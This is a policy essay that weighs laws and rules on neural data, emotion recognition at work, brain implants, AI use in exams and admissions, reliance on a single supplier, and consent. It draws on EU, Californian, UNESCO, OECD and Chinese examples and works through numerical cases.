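Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work and in education, even when an employee consents. The ban covers AI that infers emotions from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour such as facial expressions, voice or brain signals. According to the law's preamble, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so the science is doubtful and the results may be discriminatory. The preamble also cites the power that employers and schools have over the people they would be measuring. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so the ban does not cover a system that detects when a pilot is tired.

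California has gone further for brain data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new Californian laws. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or to recognise, infer or predict their emotional state, with no exception for employees who agree. A separate bill on neural data from brain–computer interfaces, SB 44, failed in February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44* (2026).

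In its April analysis of a draft of AB 1883, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the bill mainly on the grounds that people should not have to give up their privacy for a job. It also called the practices at issue scientifically questionable. The bill's union sponsors cited call centres serving the insurers MetLife and Humana, where software checked that workers sounded happy and told supervisors which of them needed the most prompting.

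Business groups replied that a broad ban would block useful tools, such as systems that hear calls for help or notice unsafe driving. Local governments feared that it could cover ordinary security cameras and ID badges. Lawmakers narrowed the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that they removed limits on facial recognition and on identifying people by how they walk, as well as a provision that would have let employees sue. The final law covers only employees, although the April draft also covered independent contractors.

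The law still allows employers to use surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but how much this permits is not entirely clear. The committee's analysis describes SmartCap, a headband for mine workers that measures brain activity to detect fatigue. The April draft ruled out collecting neural data with AI even for safety. The final wording is looser and seems to allow products like SmartCap. But SmartCap's maker says the customer owns the data, so a mining company could have years of recordings collected for safety and might want to use them to decide promotions. That would probably be illegal, but employees would find it hard to detect.

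The penalty is also fairly small, up to $500 per violation. If the firm made 50 analysts wear headbands and a court counted one violation for each, the maximum would be $25,000, though the court could add punitive damages and legal fees. A big company might be willing to pay that. The stronger deterrent may be that no reputable supplier wants to sell a product its customers can't lawfully use.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, covers more countries but does not bind them. It advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology by children and young people because their brains are still developing. It also warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. Bublitz and colleagues report that non-medical use for enhancement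 was one of the main points of contention among the states and remained unresolved.

Governments find it harder to agree on limits for healthy adults who want to enhance their own minds than for young children or employees, because these adults have the best claim to decide for themselves. Nobody can rely on a young child's consent, and many people accept that employees are under pressure to agree.

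### Why a signature is not enough at work

The objections about poor science and privacy support the same ban today, but better technology could weaken the first without weakening the second. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees have stopped caring about their work. A tool that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will flag 40 people correctly and 95 incorrectly. About 70% of the flagged employees would look bad for no reason, and signing a consent form would not make the results more accurate.

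A much better tool would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it would also reveal more about what employees are feeling, which would strengthen the privacy objection. California's argument that people should not have to give up privacy to have a job is therefore likely to last longer than the argument that the tools don't work.

Consent also works badly at work because one employee's agreement can expose another. Suppose five analysts would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 for concentration, and each of them knows their own score and can choose whether to show it to the firm:

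1. If nobody shows a score, the firm assumes that each analyst is average, at 50. The analysts with 90 and 70 gain by showing theirs.
2. The other three now have an average of 30, so the analyst with 50 gains by showing their score too.
3. The remaining two have an average of 20, so the analyst with 30 does the same.
4. Only one analyst has kept their score private, and the firm can infer that it is the lowest.

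Economists call this unravelling. The first four analysts chose freely, but the fifth lost their privacy without agreeing to anything. In practice, the process would probably stop earlier, because some people refuse on principle and others don't know how they would score. But even partial unravelling makes refusal look suspicious. If nobody may share a score with the firm, keeping one private reveals nothing.

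Such a ban stops analysts who would have scored well from proving how well they concentrate. This seems a small loss, because the firm can look at the quality of their reports instead. The analysts can still buy a headband and use it to plan their working day. The European and Californian rules restrict employers and schools rather than people who want to measure themselves, so someone who believes strongly in cognitive liberty can support the rules.

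### A moratorium on implants for healthy people

Bublitz and colleagues also want a moratorium on selling brain implants for non-medical purposes, even to willing adults, and a ban on such implants for children.

Bublitz and colleagues start from an oddity in existing law, which regulates non-medical brain implants less specifically than less invasive devices. In 2022, the EU placed non-medical devices that stimulate the brain from outside the skull in its highest risk category and required makers to reduce psychological risks as far as possible, but it put off deciding about implants. The US Food and Drug Administration might have authority over non-medical implants because they require surgery, but it had no specific rules for them when Bublitz and colleagues wrote in 2025. They found no country with clear and specific rules for these implants.

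The moratorium would last until researchers had developed and tested the Mental Impact Assessment, the compulsory check for mental side effects that Bublitz and colleagues propose. Before it ended, researchers would also need to better understand how the devices affect minds and society, and regulators would need to be able to enforce the resulting rules. The assessment would have to include detailed interviews about users' experience as well as standard psychological tests, because people may not notice a gradual change in how they think or feel. Monitoring would continue after a device went on sale, since some effects appear only when large numbers of people use it. Small companies might be unable to compete if companies had to pay for all this themselves, so Bublitz and colleagues suggest public funding and open publication of the results.

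One alternative is to let people buy the devices and sue if they are harmed. Bublitz and colleagues point to a case in Ontario, where school boards are suing social media companies for allegedly designing their products to be compulsive. Cases like this take years and start only after millions of people may have suffered harm. By then, the technology is also hard to withdraw because people rely on it in their daily lives.

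The moratorium would do little harm at the moment, because no decoding implant for enhancing healthy people is on the market, and Bublitz and colleagues see no pressing need for one. It would do more harm if a company developed a safe and clearly useful implant, and the conditions for lifting it are vague enough that opponents of such implants could always claim that society's understanding was still inadequate. Bublitz and colleagues acknowledge that some moratoria have hampered innovation, and they invite discussion of the criteria. An expiry date would help, because supporters of the moratorium would have to show every few years that the reasons for it still applied.

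A moratorium would apply to sales, so trials with healthy volunteers could continue if ethics committees approved them. Researchers could use these trials to collect the evidence needed to end the moratorium. The trials would matter because, as Bublitz and colleagues note, results from patients may not apply to consumers.

A harder problem is that one device can provide both therapy and enhancement. *Brain Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, a bioethics institute's set of recommendations to the European Commission, calls for the law to treat the two separately. An implant could start as therapy for a paralysed patient and then receive a software update that lets them control a computer faster than any healthy person can with a mouse. The moratorium would have to apply to that update, or companies could sell enhancement under a medical label. But forbidding the update would deny a disabled person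 an advantage merely because it exceeds what healthy people can do, which seems unfair.

The case for banning children's implants is stronger because someone else usually makes the decision and the child has to live with the consequences. Parents may also be under pressure, as in the experiment where they offered more for an AI subscription when other teenagers had one. Bublitz and colleagues note that the EU has already prohibited non-medical neurodevices for children. They would allow an exception only for devices that prove largely free of risk.

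Even an adult buyer may be legally unable to agree that an implant's maker will keep ownership of it. Register's principle that nobody may own part of another person has been law since the abolition of slavery. If courts applied it to implants, makers could lose their property rights in the devices whatever the contract said, and companies that plan to charge a monthly subscription for an implant's features would need a different business model.

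### Effects beyond the person measured

In a September 2026 statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies doubts that personal data rules are enough, partly because the infrastructure behind brain devices embodies political, economic and moral choices. Brain recordings from many people may also be used to train AI systems that then affect many others.

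According to Bublitz and colleagues, the implant maker Synchron hopes its devices will make it possible to collect neural data across a population to train AI. Suppose 10,000 people consent to let a company combine recordings of their brain activity with a record of how they type. If certain typing rhythms reliably accompany stress, the company can then estimate stress from the typing of a million people who never consented and have never worn a headset. An order to delete one person's data, like the one Girardi won, would hardly affect what the system can infer about everyone else.

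*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) sets out the group's five recommendations to the EU:

- Define neural data and the inferences drawn from it more clearly in data protection law, and protect both better.
- Make sure that developers build neuro-AI responsibly, including "brain foundation models", which are large AI models trained on brain recordings.
- Protect people from disproportionate control when others use such data or inferences in decisions with serious consequences.
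- Build up Europe's public capacity to govern the infrastructure.
- Check whether existing EU law is adequate for these systems.

The third recommendation could limit consent the most. An insurer that set someone's premium from their brain recordings might have disproportionate control over that person, even if the person had signed a consent form. The fourth matters for enforcement, since a regulator can't judge a brain foundation model without people who understand how it works. But the recommendations don't ban any particular product, and they leave open how much individual consent should count. They are more useful as a list of issues for EU lawmakers to examine than as rules that companies could already follow.

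China has combined cautious principles with strong support for the industry. Its 2024 ethics guidelines allow research on brain–computer interfaces that augment healthy people, but the research should be moderate, strictly regulated and clearly beneficial. Under the guidelines, researchers should also minimise negative effects on people, including on human thought. To Bublitz and colleagues, this seems to require something like a Mental Impact Assessment. A declaration of principles from the Organization of American States is stricter and would reserve cognitive enhancement for therapeutic uses.

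ChinaTechNews' *China Is Quietly Building The Ultimate Rulebook For Brain Implants* (2026) reports that China's medical device regulator has approved a third technical standard for brain–computer interfaces, which takes effect on 1 September 2027. It covers how developers collect, label, store and control access to recordings they process with AI. The regulator also gives implants priority in its approval process.

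These rules complicate the US biotechnology commission staff paper's claim that China has no privacy or security rules specific to neural data to slow it down. A standard on storage and access may well improve security, but its main purpose seems to be better datasets and more consistent development, which would help the industry grow. The reported terms give patients no right to refuse a new use of their recordings.

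### Should the source or the use of data matter?

Most of these laws have to specify which data they cover. They can protect data because it comes from the nervous system, or they can regulate how data is used, whatever its source. An October 2026 article in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter* advocates the second approach in its title, *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from*.

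The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) leans towards the second view in a paper it published the same month. The paper includes a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries, as LaCasse explains in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. The firms distinguished between physiological data, non-physiological data, inferences such as an estimate of someone's emotions, and supporting information about the device. They collected and made money from these in such different ways that the OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki thought a single set of rules was unlikely to work. She argued that rules should depend on the context, purpose and level of risk. The OECD's recommendations include clarifying who is responsible for the data, setting common standards for sharing it securely and improving international cooperation.

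Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, disagreed about where to start and would treat neural data and any inferences from it as sensitive from the moment of collection.

Two invented cases show what each side gets right. In the first, one company uses headset data to guess whether people are depressed and is right 65% of the time, while another uses their text messages and is right 80% of the time. A law that protects only brain data would restrict the less accurate system and leave the other unrestricted. In the second, a meditation app stores its users' brain recordings and does nothing harmful with them. Five years later, a better AI model can find early signs of dementia in the same recordings. A law that applied only to harmful uses would not have restricted the storage, and by then several other companies might have copies.

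A law can use both approaches. Rules based on source are useful for deciding how companies should store brain recordings and when to delete them, because nobody knows what information later models could extract from the recordings. Rules based on use are better for decisions about jobs, insurance or schooling, because people can suffer the same harm whichever data the decision relied on. AB 1883 already combines the two by restricting both collecting neural data and inferring emotions from any source.

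Whichever approach lawmakers choose, companies have to deal with the right regulator. Genser noticed that the 16 firms reported contact with medical device regulators, but almost none with data protection authorities. The sample is small, and some firms may have seen no need to contact the data protection authorities. But a medical regulator mainly checks whether a device is safe and works, so a firm could win approval without anyone asking what happens to the recordings. The UK's data protection regulator plans to consult on guidance for neural data in early 2027, which might make that question harder to overlook.

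### Deep reliance without neural data

The analyst can hand over years of drafting and judgement to an AI agent without any device recording their brain. The agent may learn from their questions that they doubt their own valuations, tend to panic when markets fall and are thinking of resigning. Most of the neural-data laws would not apply to any of this. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so even an accurate guess about the analyst's state of mind based on their messages is not neural data.

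The difference in protection is hard to justify by the sensitivity of the information. In the 2012 experiments with consumer headsets, brain signals only somewhat improved guesses about private facts, whereas people often tell a chatbot such facts outright. A good reason for giving brain recordings extra protection is that people can choose what they type but not what their brain reveals. This reason is less persuasive when a chatbot infers things the user never meant to disclose, or when an agent with access to someone's files learns things they never typed.

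The bans on emotion recognition reach a little further. The EU's covers inferences from biometric data, and under the European Commission's guidance, analysing the content of written text falls outside it. So the ban would stop an employer in Paris from using AI to detect anger in an analyst's voice on a call, but not in their emails. AB 1883 is not limited to biometric data. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes any system that collects employees' communications, so it could apply if the firm used the agent's records to work out which analysts were unhappy. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban as concerning biometric data, but the text of the law is broader.

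General privacy laws also apply to chatbots. Under EU data protection law, for example, a person can ask for a copy of their data and object to some uses of it. These rights help protect the record an assistant keeps of its user, which is often the hardest part of the assistant to replace.

But the agent could also weaken the analyst's judgement, push colleagues to adopt agents too and leave clients dependent on one supplier, all without inferring anything about anyone's mind. Extending neural-data laws to cover every inference about mental states would therefore leave most of the effects of cognitive integration untouched. Another law that Newsom signed in September 2026 is a closer match for these effects. According to ABC News, it requires companies to assess the risks of AI chatbots before launching them. Like the proposed Mental Impact Assessment, it puts a duty on the company before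 any user can consent, and it applies whether or not the product touches the brain.

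## Which rules fit which effects, and can they be enforced?

No single law could address every effect of the analyst's decision to use an agent, because the people affected lose different things. The colleague wants a fair promotion round, clients want analysts who can still spot a bad rating, and people whose information is in the firm's files want the agent kept out of those files. The table matches each effect with the narrowest rule likely to help.

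| Effect | Who bears it | Narrowest rule | Who can enforce it | Cost in freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written work stops showing who is able | Honest applicants and students, employers | AI-free exams and interviews | The university or employer | A few hours without AI |
| Readers can't tell how much a person contributed | Clients, readers, honest competitors | Disclosure of AI use | Whoever holds records of the work | Some loss of privacy |
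| People without the best tools fall behind | Poorer applicants and students | Wider access to a good tool | Whoever pays for the access | Almost none, apart from the money |
| Skills fade | Patients, clients, trainees | Periods of unaided practice | Employers and professional bodies | Some working time |
| Fewer people publish what they learn | Later learners | Public funding for shared knowledge | The state, through grants | Higher taxes |
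| Many people make the same mistake | Anyone who wants independent opinions | Variety among models | Large buyers and regulators | Some users lose their first choice |
| A device fails or lets an intruder in | The user and people nearby or in its records | Certification before sale | A product regulator | Slower and more expensive products |
| One supplier's failure stops a vital service | Patients, bank customers | Limits on dependence, with a tested fallback plan | The regulator of that industry | Extra work for firms |
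| Refusing AI costs someone a job or service | People who refuse | A human alternative and protection from dismissal | Courts and labour inspectors | Less choice for employers |

None of these rules stops an adult from using AI at home. But a rule that people can easily break mostly burdens those who obey it.

### Disclosure and detection

Asking people whether they used AI is easy, but many don't answer truthfully. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants still submitted at least one essay that a commercial detector classed as mainly AI-written. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain little of this.

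The applicants who broke the rule don't seem to have gained from it. In 2023 and 2024, the typical applicant who used AI was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant who didn't, though unmeasured differences between them could explain some of the gap. The programme didn't screen essays for AI, so its staff may have acted on suspicion. When five of them judged sample essays, they found a random AI-written essay more suspicious than a random human-written one about 70% of the time. This is better than guessing, but some honest applicants probably lost marks because their essays seemed AI-written.

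Professional writers may not be much more open. Isley and colleagues cite a finding by Russell and colleagues that American newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. Disclosure is easier to enforce when the work leaves records. The investment firm can log which reports its agent drafted, so clients don't have to rely on each analyst's honesty.

AI detectors have a history of wrongly flagging work by people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged, as the rate fell to 11.6% when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary.

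Accuracy still varies widely between products. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Several flagged fewer than 1% of the texts, while one flagged all of them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors on abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, but after an AI model had lightly edited the abstracts, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of them. They also missed most deliberately disguised AI text.

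Suppose a university lets students polish their English with AI but not write essays with it. Out of 1,000 students, 650 use no AI, 300 polish their own work, and 50 submit AI-written essays disguised to avoid detection. If the university relied on a detector that flags half of the polished essays, a few of the disguised ones and none of the unaided ones, it would accuse about 150 students who followed the rules and only a few who broke them.

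A detector's result can therefore be a reason to ask a student about an essay, but not proof of cheating. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends combining take-home work with supervised writing, so that teachers can compare the two.

### Supervised and oral exams

English universities are under pressure to supervise more of their exams. In November 2026, their regulator, the Office for Students, urged them to consider returning to in-person, closed-book exams, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that universities could face sanctions if they don't assess students reliably.

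An economics course at Brown University shows how much supervision can matter. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that students averaged 96 on a take-home midterm, compared with earlier averages ranging from the 60s to the 80s. The professor then held the final exam in person, and the average fell to 48, according to *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica. Another 27 students dropped the course or missed the final, and 22 of them had scored 100 on the midterm.

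The fall from 96 to 48 doesn't measure the effect of AI precisely. The two exams had different questions, and the promise of take-home exams may have attracted weaker students, since 86 people enrolled in a course that normally had at most 30. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason why so many students with perfect scores would avoid a supervised exam.

Some universities object to giving up technology. *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a provost's view that such exams test students' skills poorly. Many students also want to learn to use AI well. In *Making AI work for students*, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) describe research with nearly 100 students. Most considered AI skills essential after university, though some felt pressure to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn. A university could respond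 to both concerns by holding some exams without AI and setting other work that requires it.

Oral exams can test whether students understand work they did at home, but examining 300 students for 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Scale was the most consistent objection at a computing teachers' workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026). AI examiners might reduce the time teachers spend. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) presents a system at New York University that questions students aloud about their own work. Three language models then grade the transcript separately, read one another's assessments and revise their own.

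In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) used a similar system to question a whole class about programs the students had submitted. The oral scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07) but a moderate correlation with students' average grades (0.42). This suggests that good code is no longer much evidence that a student understands it. Average grades are also an imperfect measure of understanding. A single AI examiner could repeat a mistake across a whole class, for instance by misunderstanding an accent, so students should be able to appeal to a human.

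Keeping AI out of exam rooms is also getting harder. An expert in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) warns that banning AI glasses won't solve the problem. Invigilators can still inspect glasses, though, which makes a ban on AI easier to enforce in exams than for essays written unobserved at home.

### Practice, public knowledge and variety

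Airlines dealt with fading skills long before AI agents existed. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration noticed more errors in manual flying and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The investment firm could require each analyst to write one report a month unaided. It is unclear how much practice would be enough, but the firm could find out by comparing unaided reports over time.

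Public funding can support people who share what they learn, for example by paying doctors to write up unusual cases or programmers to maintain free guides. This costs taxpayers money, but unlike a cap on AI accuracy, it doesn't make anyone's advice worse.

Requiring variety among models can make some people's advice worse. If a health service divided its hospitals equally among three independent models, a fault in one would affect a third of them instead of all. But if one model is clearly better, patients at two-thirds of the hospitals would get worse care every day to protect against a rare shared failure. Variety is therefore easiest to justify when the models are of similar quality. Patients would give up less quality of care if the service used the best model everywhere and had a different one check its riskiest decisions.

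### Economic disincentives in place of bans

Some habits are too widespread for anyone to supervise and not harmful enough to ban. The philosopher Veljko Dubljević considered a similar problem with healthy people's use of stimulants like Ritalin. Dubljević (2013), in *Prohibition or Coffee Shops*, defends an "Economic Disincentives Model", which would keep some of these drugs legal but make them expensive and inconvenient to use:

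- An existing medicines agency would license companies to sell a drug to healthy adults.
- Buyers would need their own licence. They would pay for a course on the drug's effects, pass an exam, take out extra medical insurance and have a medical test every year. Anyone who abused the drug would lose their licence.
- The state would regulate prices, limit profits and tax both the drug and its makers, who would also have to invest in drugs for rare diseases.
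- The money would pay for medical necessities for the worst-off people, and any remainder would go to education.

In the earlier *Cognitive Enhancement, Rational Choice and Justification* (2012), Dubljević compares the user's licence to a driving licence. Drivers also pay for training, pass a test, buy insurance and pay fuel taxes, and few people think this violates their freedom.

Dubljević prefers this model to a tax like the one on tobacco, partly because a state that depended on the revenue might be reluctant to ban a drug that proved dangerous. But the model covers only slow-release forms of methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin. Dubljević would ban the production and sale of amphetamines and fast-acting methylphenidate for enhancement, because they are easier to abuse.

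Parts of the model could work for professions that use AI. A professional body could require members who delegate judgement to AI to take a course, pass a yearly test without AI and carry insurance. Insurers could then charge more for risky uses. If giving an AI agent access to all of a firm's files raised the yearly chance of a $2 million breach from 1% to 3%, the expected yearly cost would rise by $40,000, and the firm's premium would probably rise by at least that much. But licensing every chatbot user would be impractical, since people can download free AI models and run them on their own computers.

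Charges also work poorly against races for large prizes. In the game with two applicants for a job worth 100, integrating with AI makes each applicant better off by 20, whatever the other does. With a tax of 15, both would still integrate, and each would be 15 poorer. To stop the race, the tax would have to exceed 20, or 290 if the job were worth 1,000. An AI-free interview therefore suits a contest for a valuable job better than a charge does, while charges suit gradual effects like fading skill.

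### Certifying devices and limiting dependence on one supplier

Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to give the regulator a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. This should make implants safer, but the plan is of little use if the maker goes bankrupt. A regulator could also require the maker to deposit its software with a third party, so that another company could maintain it.

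Supplier failures can affect whole industries, and the EU already has rules about this in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. A company must keep a register of its technology contracts. Before it relies on a supplier for an important function, it must consider how hard that supplier would be to replace and have a plan for leaving. The law doesn't set a maximum share for any supplier.

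EU supervisors can also designate suppliers as critical to the financial system and inspect them directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A supplier that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The supervisors' safety recommendations are not binding, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial companies to stop using the supplier.

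This is a good model for AI because it leaves each company free to choose its supplier and makes it prepare for that supplier's failure. But the first list included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and a written exit plan doesn't show that anyone can still do the work. The investment firm would learn more by switching its agent off for a day each year. Hospitals need similar rules at least as much as banks do, since a patient may not be able to wait for the system to come back.

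### People who refuse

Existing law provides some basis for human alternatives to AI. With some exceptions, EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. This right protects people little if a human official approves whatever the AI recommends. It also depends on officials keeping the skill to decide without AI, so practice without AI helps people who refuse AI as well as people who use it.

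Protection from dismissal should probably be stronger the closer the technology gets to the person's body. In 2006 Wisconsin made it illegal to require someone to have a microchip implanted, and several other US states have passed similar laws. A ban like this should cover brain implants too.

An equally strong right to refuse office software would go too far. A rule could instead require a firm to show that a job requires AI before dismissing someone who refuses to use it. If an analyst working without AI wrote six good reports a month and colleagues using AI agents each wrote ten, the firm might have to keep the analyst on but could pay a smaller bonus.

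### A job applicant, a doctor, and a trader or soldier

The four parts of the test are how large the effect on others is, whether they agreed to it or can avoid it, whether it is reversible, and whether a milder remedy would work.

**A job applicant writes a cover letter with AI.** The effect on each competitor is small, but employers learn much less from letters once most applicants do this. Applicants agree to compete only under the employer's rules. A rejected candidate can usually apply elsewhere, and employers have a mild remedy in live interviews or paid trial tasks. The applicant's own consent is therefore enough if the employer allows AI, and the employer's rule should decide if it doesn't. A law against AI-written letters is unnecessary.

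**A doctor relies on AI to find growths during bowel examinations.** A missed cancer can kill, and the patient can't tell that the doctor missed it. A patient can agree to the use of AI in their own examination, but the doctor's fading skill may harm a different patient when the system is down. Consent from the doctor and the first patient is therefore not enough. A ban would also do harm, because doctors generally find more growths with AI.

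Having doctors practise without AI is a milder remedy, but it can harm patients if done during real examinations. If the AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, switching it off in one examination out of 20 would leave a growth undetected in about four more patients per 1,000. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, without risk to patients. Hospitals and professional bodies can require this and track how doctors perform without AI. The law should still require certified systems and fallback plans, because patients can't check these for themselves.

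**A trader gets an implant to react faster.** Trading programs already react in far less than a thousandth of a second, so an implant that saved a tenth of a second would give an advantage only over other human traders. Those traders agreed to compete and can usually recover from a lost trade. An exchange could also make speed less valuable without banning implants. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, though offsetting a tenth of a second would require a much longer delay. A fault that made hundreds of implants send wrong orders at once would be more serious, but exchanges can halt trading. The trader's consent and the exchange's rules may therefore be enough to deal with the competition. Laws are still needed to certify the implant and stop employers from demanding it.

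**A soldier gets an implant to control weapons.** Soldiers can't easily refuse orders or resign, so their consent is weak evidence of what they want. A faulty or hijacked weapon might also kill civilians, who haven't agreed to that risk. In most cases, soldiers could use ordinary controllers, which are less invasive. The law should forbid commanders from ordering soldiers to get an implant, require independent safety checks, and guarantee care or removal after service. Many states already have a treaty duty to review whether new weapons are lawful, but that duty doesn't focus on soldiers' interests.

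### When only one side holds back

A country that adopted these rules for soldiers might worry that its rivals would not. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) argues that AI development can be a prisoner's dilemma, like the competition that keeps working hours long. Dasdan compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds the conditions for AI less favourable on most of them. These ratings are Dasdan's own judgement, but AI agents do seem harder to count than missiles.

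Competitors who meet repeatedly have more reason to cooperate. Suppose two firms play the applicants' game repeatedly, and each counts the next round as worth 90% of the current one. If both always hold back, each earns 50 a round, worth 500 in total. A firm that cheats earns 70 in the first round, but if its rival notices and stops holding back, it earns only 40 a round from then on. Its total is then 430, so it would have done better to hold back. But if the rival has only a 5% chance of noticing in each round, cheating until it is caught is worth about 607 to the firm. The agreement holds only if the chance of detection is at least 22% a round. Anti-doping agencies seem to catch a much smaller share of cheats than that each year.

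The disadvantage of adopting a rule alone depends on the kind of rule. A hospital with a good fallback plan is safer in an outage even if no other hospital has one. A country that pays for public knowledge benefits from it, although other countries benefit too. But in a contest for rank, as in sport, restraint achieves little unless the rule covers all the competitors.

A large market can sometimes impose rules on foreign companies without an international agreement. Under the EU's rules for finance, a critical technology supplier from outside the EU has to set up a subsidiary there within a year for financial companies to keep using it. A smaller country would have less leverage, because the supplier might leave. Such a country could pass a law that takes effect only once enough competing countries have adopted similar rules.

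Defenders of individual choice can reply that voluntary groups should try restraint first. They can argue that clients who value unaided judgement will pay more for it, and that if nobody does, it may not be worth much. This argument is persuasive for clients who can judge what they are buying, but it doesn't help patients who can't tell that a growth was missed, or people whose details are in the firm's files.

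Supporters of targeted rules would regulate the contest or the dangerous use, not the technology itself. Supporters of precaution worry that such rules may come too late. Hila gives them some support by arguing that unchecked delegation lowers standards and that this can become hard to reverse. Early rules might prevent this, but they would rest on weaker evidence.

### When regulators err or serve incumbents

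A rule can also make things worse if the regulator is mistaken, or if established companies shape it to keep out competitors. Suppose certifying a device costs $2 million. That is $20 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers, but $2,000 per customer for a start-up with 1,000. The established company might reasonably support the rule for safety's sake and also welcome the lack of competition.

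Companies can also weaken the parts of a rule that cost them most. Dubljević expects them to resist price controls and special taxes, and suggests that a state might adopt only the model's licences for producers and users. Users would still have to pay for courses and exams, while the companies would keep their profits.

Defenders of individual choice see these as reasons to rely on liability, insurance and better information instead, so that people can correct their own mistakes without waiting for a regulator to admit an error. But people can't sue over a harm they never discover, and insurers can't easily price one that nobody has measured. Supporters of targeted rules would rather limit the damage a bad rule can do. They could exempt small companies from the costlier requirements where the risk is low, subsidise safety tests, and give each rule an expiry date.

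The Centre for Future Generations defends a more precautionary approach. It argues that waiting for clinical diagnoses means acting only after a product has harmed people for months or years. It says regulators should instead ask whether a particular feature contributes to harm in a known way, even if they can't prove that the feature caused a given person's depression. The Centre also acknowledges that enforcement authorities often lack the expertise, resources or political will to act.

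Requiring less proof of harm would catch more harmful features but also block more harmless ones. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 features, 10 of which are harmful. With a strict standard of proof, it blocks 3 harmful features and 1 harmless one. With a looser standard, it blocks 8 harmful features and 18 harmless ones. The looser standard catches 5 more harmful features but blocks 17 more harmless ones, so it is better only if missing a harmful feature is more than 3.4 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is plausible for a brain implant that only surgery can remove, but much less so for a writing assistant that the company can change the next day.
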